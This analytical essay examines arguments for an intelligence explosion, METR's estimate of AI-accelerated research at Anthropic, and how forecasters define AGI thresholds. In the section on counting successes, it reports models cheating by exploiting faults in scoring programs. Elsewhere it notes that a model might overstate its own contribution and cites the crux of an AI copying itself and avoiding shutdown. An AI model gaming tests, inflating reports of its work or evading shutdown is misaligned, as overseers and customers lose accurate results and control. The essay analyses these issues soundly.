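In the examples from games, whether improvement is linear or exponential depends on the choice of scale. Chess and Go use Elo ratings, on which a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one at any skill level. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating grows linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a factor of about ten each decade. The other three examples are more persuasive, because a more accurate weather forecast is valuable in itself. Thorstad invites defenders to offer a measure that does grow exponentially. One candidate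 is now the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, though it covers only certain kinds of work.

Thorstad raises a definitional objection only once, against the claim that intelligence grows in proportion to hardware. The number of transistors in the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, so the claim implies that computers became about 33 million times more intelligent. He asks what "intelligence" could mean if that is true, and why intelligence in that sense should bring a proportionate ability to design better machines. This is a fair use of a definitional objection because it challenges one numerical claim without dismissing the whole argument.

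He also finds an equivocation in Chalmers's comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. The example is about skill at design, but the original thesis was about intelligence, and some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was yet unable to design a computer. Chalmers can avoid the equivocation by letting G be design ability throughout, but then the example fails because it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything.

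### Limits on self-improvement

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers virtually all domains of interest. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, points out that an intelligence explosion requires far fewer domains, only those that help a machine make itself more intelligent. Researchers can study these one at a time, so Benthall sets aside the vague word "intelligence" and asks how hard it would be to improve at particular tasks.

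He starts from Bostrom's own equation,

dI/dt = O / R,

where *I* is the system's intelligence, *O* is the effort that goes into improving it and *R* is "recalcitrance", its resistance to improvement. If *O* rises in proportion to *I* and *R* stays constant, growth is exponential. Benthall observes that *R* might rise too. If it rises in proportion to *I*, it cancels the extra effort and growth is only linear.

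Suppose that a system starts at the human level, where *I* is 1, and improves at first by 0.1 a year. It reaches 100 in about 46 years if recalcitrance is constant, 180 years if recalcitrance rises with the square root of *I*, and 990 years if it rises in proportion to *I*. Bostrom gives no units for these quantities, as Benthall complains, so we can't use the equation to predict which case will occur.

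Benthall then looks at prediction, which he considers part of nearly every other useful ability. He models a machine that starts with some beliefs and updates them on new data using Bayes' theorem. It could predict better by calculating more accurately or faster, starting from better beliefs, or collecting better data. Accuracy can't improve once the calculation is perfect, and the hardware limits speed. The machine can't improve its starting beliefs by thinking, because they are by definition the ones it has before it learns anything. More data and faster hardware would help, but the machine has to get those from outside. He concludes that a machine couldn't set off an intelligence explosion just by rewriting its own program.

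The limits are real, but he doesn't show that they are close. For most practical problems, a perfect calculation would take far more computing power than anyone has, so machines could keep finding better approximations for a long time. In Chalmers's argument, each machine also builds a successor. A machine that has learned from millions of patient records which treatments tend to work can build that knowledge into its successor's starting beliefs, even though it can't revise its own.

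Only Benthall's point about data and hardware holds up. It counts heavily against the old idea of a program that becomes superintelligent overnight in isolation, but much less against superintelligence developed by an AI company that buys more chips every month and collects data from its customers. Benthall says that his argument isn't decisive and that the difficulty of getting data depends on a system's surroundings. Evidence that machines could keep making large improvements with the same hardware and data would count against his argument.

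### AI research as the capacity that amplifies itself

Programming was Chalmers's example of a G, and AI research is an even more direct one, since better AI researchers could build better AI researchers. In the past two years, it has become possible to try to measure this effect. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks test what a model can do, not how much it speeds up the development of other models. Evidence of that speedup has to come from inside the AI companies.

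Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an index of this kind in September 2026. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks involved in AI research and rated how far current systems automate each one. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that at AL3, AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

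According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was rated AL3 or above, and none was rated AL5. Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings. About 30,000 agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

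This striking result measures how much of the work AI does, but the premise about G concerns what the work produces. A company could give AI 90 per cent of its research tasks and still progress no faster if the remaining tenth was the bottleneck, or if the agents mostly ran experiments that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. The ratings are also open to doubt, because a model that overestimates its own contribution would raise the score.

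### How much faster progress has become

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the effect on progress itself. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, drawing on internal data and about fifteen interviews. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, quotes the results at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

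The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the amount of computation used to train models wasn't the cause. It attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If both figures are right, AI has added about 70 per cent to the earlier pace, and other causes have added about 20 per cent.

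Earlier estimates were lower. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, put the speedup at 1.5 or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR explained that its figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private estimate was just below two. These numbers are too uncertain for the difference between slightly under two and two to matter much.

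One better reason for caution is that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. METR also warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its rivals tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

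Outsiders can't check most of this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that a full account could help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions. It counts in METR's favour that its team, as Mowshowitz notes, hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration.

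Employees' own impressions are far less reliable. In informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model thought it made them about twelve times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, and had found that programmers' estimates of their own speedup could be quite unreliable. In experiments described in a February update, METR (2026) compared how long open-source programmers took on tasks with and without AI. In early 2025 they took 19 per cent longer with it. In a later study, returning programmers took about 18 per cent less time and new recruits about 4 per cent less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true gain could be much larger, because the study missed some of the programmers and tasks that benefit most from AI.

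Amdahl's law could also explain the gap between twelve and two. If AI made people twelve times as fast at 52 per cent of the work and no faster at the rest, they would do all of it 1.9 times as fast. The employees' estimate could then be correct for the tasks they had in mind but too high for the company as a whole.

### What the acceleration shows about G

If METR is right, better AI is already helping people build better AI, and by more than a trivial amount. That is evidence against the view that a machine's skill at programming would make no difference to the design of its successors. It is far from establishing Chalmers's premise, though, because strict tracking is about how much each system improves on its creator, and METR measured improvement per year. If Anthropic had finished each new model in half the time, with the same gain per model, its improvement per year would have doubled.

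Thorstad objected that Chalmers's example of Turing sampled only one point on a curve. The same objection applies here because METR has measured only one year at one company. But Anthropic's acceleration is harder to attribute to early luck, since it came after years of enormous investment in AI, whereas the Turing example came from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful.

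If a self-amplifying capacity exists, the pace of progress should keep rising as models improve, even if staff and computing power continue to grow at the same rate. If Thorstad is right, each further gain in the models should add less to the pace, and progress should eventually slow down unless companies spend ever more money. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

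Waiting for people currently causes much of the delay in the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude produced more code, human review became the constraint at Anthropic. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes a study of the company's workforce in which agents spent around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. Even an infinitely fast agent would shorten such a session by only about 20 per cent. One person can run several sessions at once, so the company as a whole loses less time than this suggests. Still, faster models alone won't remove the delay. People would also have to supervise the agents less or trust other machines to supervise them.

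Whether they could do so safely depends partly on whether AI has good judgment about research as well as skill at engineering. These may be separate abilities, and one may be well ahead of the other. According to McCandlish's statement in ETV Bharat, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. That conclusion fits this possibility.

Chalmers's argument allows for two abilities that amplify each other, so this kind of unevenness wouldn't refute it. But a defender who points to rapid progress in programming would have to show that research judgment is improving as well, or that people can keep supplying it without slowing progress.

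### Whether other abilities rise with it

Even if AI research ability exploded, most other abilities might lag behind. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel expect something like this in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence, much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments, and conclude that any single scale for it would depend on arbitrary weights.

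Some writers call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI combines abilities in unfamiliar patterns. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests and still fail at counting. In people, a high IQ score may be a sign of other abilities, but we can't assume the same of a machine. One absurd mistake also doesn't show that a machine lacks ability in general. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but so do people, as optical illusions show.

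Critics and enthusiasts can both make the mistake of judging an AI system's ability at one task by its performance at another. A chatbot's failure at a child's puzzle doesn't show that it will never outdo people at military planning, and a high exam score doesn't show that it is skilled at military planning.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will probably remain better than AI at some kinds of task as long as AI has a different architecture from the brain. They therefore think a system that beats people in virtually all domains is much less likely than one with great strengths and serious weaknesses. The difference in architecture is a good reason to expect AI to make different mistakes, but a weaker reason to expect people to stay ahead in any particular domain. A pocket calculator, for example, works nothing like a brain, yet it beats nearly everyone at every kind of arithmetic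 it can do.

Their evidence for weak correlations comes mostly from comparisons between animal species and from the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued that human intellect consists of many separate abilities. This evidence is as weak a guide to machines as the evidence for a general factor in human intelligence.

Uneven abilities are compatible with Chalmers's second premise, because loose tracking doesn't require abilities to rise at the same rate. Suppose a machine is at 10 times the human level in AI research and half the human level in negotiation, and its successor is at 1,000 times and 5 times. The gap between the two abilities has grown from 20-fold to 200-fold, but the successor is much better than people at negotiation, while the first machine was worse. The premise would fail for negotiation if that ability levelled off, say at 0.8 times the human level, however good the machines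 became at AI research. Researchers can't distinguish these two cases by looking at one system's strengths and weaknesses, so they have to follow the same ability through several generations.

The Epoch index might suggest that abilities rise together. *Epoch AI*, a set of notes on the organization's work, explains that the index uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, to estimate one ability score for each model from its results on many benchmarks. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. If a single score predicts most of a model's results, models that do well on one benchmark generally do well on the others.

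If models that score higher on programming benchmarks also score higher on medical ones, that would be weaker evidence for Chalmers's premise than it sounds. Newer models may be better at both because companies gave them more computing power and more data about everything, so the correlation wouldn't show that gains in programming cause gains in medicine. Similarly, taller children know more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age, but making a child taller wouldn't improve the child's vocabulary. Chalmers's premise also requires the abilities to stay connected when machines are improving one another far beyond today's levels. Finally, the benchmarks leave out most of what is hard to score, such as winning the trust of a foreign government.

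Researchers could separate these explanations better by giving one model a lot of extra training in programming and AI research only, then testing it on negotiation, biology and planning. If it improved at these too, the abilities would be connected in the way the premise requires, at least over the range tested. If it did not improve, defenders would have to rely on Chalmers's indirect route, in which a machine that is brilliant at building AI builds another that is brilliant at medicine.

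Benthall's point about data matters for that route. A machine can test its own attempts at programming in seconds, as it can with Go, whereas medicine needs slow trials and a diplomatic strategy may never get a clear result. The abilities that machines can practise and check quickly may well improve early, and the others much later. This would matter a great deal for the argument about human extinction, because persuading and outmanoeuvring people may be among the later ones. But a machine that talks to millions of people every day gets plenty of feedback on persuasion, so that ability may not be slow to improve.

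Chilson and Schwitzgebel's prediction is difficult to test as it stands. People will probably always beat a given machine at some task, so a critic who may choose the task afterwards can't be proved wrong. A fair test would need both sides to agree in advance on a list of important abilities. If machines overtook people on the whole list, still being better at something else would be little comfort. If machines became far better than people at AI research and, several generations later, still couldn't run a company or win a negotiation, that would be strong evidence against Chalmers's second premise, at least for those abilities.

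## How forecasters fix a threshold and what it changes

Forecasters have to agree in advance on what would count as an event happening, or nobody could say afterwards whose forecast was right. They do this by writing resolution criteria, the conditions that decide whether the event has happened. These work like operational definitions, because people can apply them without first agreeing on what intelligence is.

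### Two questions about general AI

The forecasting website Metaculus has two long-running questions about when someone will announce a general AI system. An early version of one, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, calls AGI "rather difficult to precisely define" and therefore sets four tasks that a typical college-educated person could do easily. Metaculus now calls a system that can do all four "weakly general". The other question sets harder tasks, which at least some people must be able to do. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies that question to a prediction market and gives its conditions in full.

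| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to unmask the machine |
| Knowledge and language | Score 90% on Winograd schemas | Score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a large set of exam questions |
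| Problem solving | Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, from images of the pages | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems with a single answer to each |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Control a robot that assembles a model Ferrari from written instructions |
| Median date in July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
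| Newer median date | September 2027 | November 2030 |

A Winograd schema is a sentence in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to, as in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." Both questions require a single system to pass all four tests and to be integrated enough to explain, for example, how it answered an exam question, so a company can't qualify by bundling a game-playing program with a separate chatbot.

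Both medians have moved earlier since July, by about one year and two years respectively. They are still very uncertain, with the middle half of the probability for general AI running from March 2028 to October 2036.

Whether a machine passes a Turing test depends on the test's format and the maker's rules as well as the machine's ability. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes an experiment in which people talked for five minutes with another person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They took the AI for the human 73 per cent of the time. A two-hour test with judges trying to identify the machine would be much harder to pass. A judge could also ask for something the maker forbids the machine to provide, and a refusal might give the machine away. The company's rules could then delay the date the machine passes, even if it already had the necessary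 ability.

A system could pass all eight tests and still be unable to run a company or plan a war, so neither date is a forecast of superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Metaculus asks separately how long it will take to go from weakly general AI to superintelligent AI, and the median answer is 28 months. Counting from September 2027, that would be January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI.

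It seems absurd that superintelligence should arrive before general AI. Part of the explanation is statistical, since adding medians can give misleading results and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. The criteria may also contribute, because a machine might outthink people in almost every field before a robot could build the model car that the general AI criteria require.

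### Better than nine professionals in ten

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a much higher threshold. In April and May 2026, the institute surveyed a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of forecasting. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

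The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median expert expects it to happen in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047.

People often quote the year 2050 without the condition. The chance of AGI by then is only

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4,

or 40 per cent. For the overall chance to reach 50 per cent, the conditional chance has to reach 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5 per cent. The experts' conditional forecast reaches 50 per cent in 2050 and 75 per cent in 2065, so if it rises steadily in between, the overall chance reaches 50 per cent in about 2057. This is only a rough figure, because it combines median answers to different questions.

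The word "every" makes the institute's definition stricter than Bostrom's, which refers to "virtually all" domains. A machine that outdid the best engineers, lawyers and accountants would not qualify if it couldn't match good psychotherapists. The institute's definition is also weaker in one way, since a system only has to outperform people, while Bostrom's requires it to greatly exceed them.

A footnote to the same article instead defines the threshold as the first year in which a commercial system exceeds top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system that was better than nine in ten professionals but worse than the best would meet the main text's definition but not the footnote's.

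The panel is also forecasting what its own members will agree on. This gives the question a clear answer even if the conditions are hard to check, but it makes the result easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute reworded an earlier result after critics pointed out that it had presented a forecast of panellists' opinions as the probability of an event. For example, if everyone is sure that one panellist in five will eventually describe AI progress as rapid, the expected share is 20 per cent, but the chance that most of the panel will do so is zero.

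The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, uses milestones inside AI companies because it wants to predict when AI will speed up its own development. One milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Later milestones include an AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and a superintelligence that is twice as far ahead of the best humans as they are of the median professional.

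That last milestone compares two distances, as Chalmers's AI++ does, so it needs a scale to measure them. The Automated Coder milestone needs no scale, because it depends on whether a company would rather fire its engineers than give up the AI. But a company would also rather fire its engineers than give up computers, so this preference can show that a tool is indispensable without showing that it is better than the engineers. Companies will probably never face this choice, so someone has to judge what they would do.

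### Defining AI by its effects

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on AI risk, defined transformative AI, roughly, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a more significant one. He was deciding what the foundation should fund, so the size of AI's effects mattered more to him than how closely a machine resembled a person. His definition leaves open which abilities would produce those effects. A set of systems that could only do scientific research might qualify, even if none of them could pass a Turing test.

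His colleague Ajeya Cotra made the definition numerical in her 2020 report on AI timelines. She counted software as transformative if it would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, from 2 or 3 per cent a year to 20 or 30 per cent, assuming people used it wherever it was profitable. An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year takes twenty-three years to double, while one that grows by 30 per cent takes less than three.

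Under Cotra's assumption about profitable use, slow adoption doesn't affect whether software counts as transformative. If governments banned AI from hospitals and schools, the software could still be transformative. But nobody could tell from economic statistics alone whether it was, because they would have to estimate how fast the economy would have grown without the bans.

Metaculus forecasters expect annual growth in world output to be well below 20 per cent five years after AGI. Their median forecast is 7.4 per cent, with a middle range of 3.4 to 11.6 per cent. Only thirty-five people made a forecast, and they were predicting actual growth, not the growth that would occur if people used AI wherever it was profitable. Even so, the gap is a good reason not to use a date for AGI as a date for transformative AI.

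### Every task and every occupation

Forecasters can give very different answers about thresholds that are almost identical. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. One question concerned "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Another concerned "full automation of labor", the point when machines can do the same for every *occupation*.

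Both questions asked respondents to consider what would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it, and to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Since occupations consist largely of tasks, machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it, yet the researchers' answers to the two questions were decades apart.

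| Survey round | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site. AI Impacts ran that survey round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026, so the answers predate nearly two years of progress in AI.

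Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation that would be among the last that machines could replace. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles. Some may have assumed that occupations involve physical work and tasks do not, or thought about adoption despite the instructions. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, but expecting a disruption seems unlikely to account for a delay of seventy years.

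Forecasts also depended heavily on whether the question asked for a year or a probability. Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought the chance of an event would reach each of three levels, including 50 per cent. The other half gave the event's probability within set periods, such as ten, twenty and fifty years. For machines that can do every task, the first method gave a 50 per cent chance within seventeen years and the second within thirty-four. Grace and colleagues don't know which method is more accurate, so they combine the results with equal weight.

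A review of forecasting methods, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), cites the gap between tasks and occupations as a weakness of expert surveys. But it says the question about tasks concerned machines that "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That definition, which comes from an older survey by Müller and Bostrom, sets a much lower threshold than doing every task better than people, so a reader of the review would think the researchers had good reason to give such different dates.

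Saying that AI researchers expect machines to surpass people in 2042 makes no sense without stating which question they answered. The surveys are better evidence of how opinions have changed. Both dates moved earlier in 2023 and again in 2024, so the trend doesn't depend on a single wording.

Even the trend may partly reflect a change of mood. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for machines doing every task moved thirteen years earlier, while the dates for thirty-two particular tasks included in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average. If researchers had based the first forecast on their expectations about particular tasks, one would expect the two shifts to be more alike. ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys, and it may have changed people's general impression of AI more than their view of any one task.

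Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the surveys' methods. The sample warrants caution, because AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses from 19,874 invitations in the 2024 round and, according to Portfolio, thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented. But even a perfect sample wouldn't remove the effect of wording, because people asked about occupations would still be answering a different question from people asked about tasks.

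The analysts' choices also affect the date. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts have to fit a curve to each person's three answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgment. Suppose three researchers are certain that an event will happen in 2030, 2040 and 2150 respectively. If analysts average the probabilities, as AI Impacts does, the combined chance passes 50 per cent in 2040. If they average the dates, they get 2073.

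The same choice arises with probabilities. In the 2024 round, AI Impacts asked respondents to estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent, but the mean was 18 per cent because a minority gave very high figures.

### How to count a success

METR's time horizon has a precise definition, but estimates of it can vary widely with how runs are scored. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted runs in which the model had cheated.

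A model might exploit a fault in the scoring program instead of doing the task. Counting that as a success gives a higher estimate than counting it as a failure. Both choices have some justification, since the program did accept the model's answer, but a customer who wanted working software wouldn't be satisfied.

The estimates can differ so much because success may fall only slowly as tasks get longer. Suppose a model's success rate drops by five percentage points each time task length doubles. If counting cheating as success adds twenty points to every rate, the length at which the model succeeds half the time doubles four times, becoming sixteen times as long. METR had said in May that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, which casts doubt on two of the three values for GPT-5.6 Sol.

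Forecasts that rely on METR's numbers inherit this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what length of task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026. The median answer was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. In May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. When forecasts and results are this close, which forecasts turn out to be right could depend on a rule about cheating.

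ARC-AGI-3, a test of small interactive games without instructions, led to a similar dispute in September 2026. People can solve all of its games. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day: 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's input.

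OpenAI said Astra "saturates" the test. The foundation treated the lower score as the one to compare with other models' scores, and said it wasn't claiming Astra was AGI. An article in The Next Web argued that the higher score came from the harness, not the model. The Spanish newspaper Expansión ran the headline "AGI has arrived" over an article that reported an objection from Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of claims about AI.

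Part of this dispute is about what "Astra" refers to. If it means the model, 62.7 per cent is the fairer score, because other models can use the same harness. If it means everything OpenAI supplies, 99.9 per cent is also a real result. The higher score may be more useful for predicting what AI will do in the world, since customers use a model together with its software, but that depends on whether OpenAI's features help with a wide range of work or mostly with games like these.

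Neither score could establish that Astra is AGI, because even a perfect score would show only that it can learn unfamiliar games, not that it meets the Forecasting Research Institute's conditions for lawyers and engineers. A critic could therefore accept 99.9 per cent as the correct score and consistently deny that AGI had arrived.

### Whether forecasters disagree about the facts

The median dates for general AI on Metaculus and for AGI on the institute's panel are about twenty years apart, but they may be compatible. A machine could pass exams, hold a two-hour conversation and build a model Ferrari in 2030, yet remain worse than a good lawyer until 2050. Under Chalmers's test for verbal disputes, people would stop saying "AGI" and list the conditions instead, and one person could then accept both dates.

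Forecasts of extinction also depend on what the question covers. Metaculus forecasters give a 1 per cent chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI, while researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a median of 10 per cent. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because the researchers' question also covered outcomes in which people survive but are left powerless, and it didn't limit the disaster to the first five years.

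Forecasts still differ when everyone answers the same question. The institute asked when AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The public may understand the test less well, but all three groups were given the same threshold.

A conditional question can help find the source of a disagreement. If two people assume the same development has happened and still predict different effects, they can't be disagreeing only about when it will happen. METR (2025) and the institute asked such questions in a pilot survey of eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, who predicted how far progress would accelerate and how society would change given several hypothetical developments.

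The institute had already used conditional questions in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It brought together twenty-two people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned participants were experts in relevant fields, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. Both groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The institute gave them a detailed definition of existential catastrophe, which included human extinction and a collapse from which civilization would not recover.

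By the end, the concerned group's median was 20 per cent and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. Neither group had moved substantially towards the other. The institute found moderate evidence against the idea that they disagreed because they had misunderstood or failed to engage with each other's arguments. If the dispute had been merely verbal, it should have shrunk far more, since the groups had an agreed definition and eight weeks to clear up misunderstandings.

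The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their forecasts most. One of the best was whether evaluators such as METR would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap of twenty percentage points by only about one point.

Invented numbers show how such an important discovery could do so little to bring people together. Suppose a concerned expert gives an 80 per cent chance that evaluators will find this ability by 2030. She would raise her forecast of catastrophe to 22.5 per cent if they did and lower it to 10 per cent if they didn't. These are consistent with her present forecast, since

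0.8 × 22.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 20.

A sceptic gives a 10 per cent chance that evaluators will find the ability. He would raise his forecast to 0.3 per cent if they did and lower it to 0.1 per cent if they didn't, which gives a weighted average of 0.12 per cent, his present forecast. If they find it, the gap between the two forecasters grows from about 20 percentage points to 22, because the sceptic's forecast hardly changes. If they don't, the gap shrinks to about 10.

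The institute concluded that different expectations about the years to 2030 explained little of the disagreement, and that different expectations about the longer term explained much more. The groups were much closer when they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, which included a major fall in population and very low well-being as well as extinction. The sceptics' median forecast that AI would cause such harm was 30 per cent, and the concerned group's was 40 per cent. Since the question changed both the period and the range of harms, the answers don't show which change mattered more. But they show that many of the sceptics thought AI could do terrible damage and mainly doubted that it would cause extinction or permanent collapse this century.
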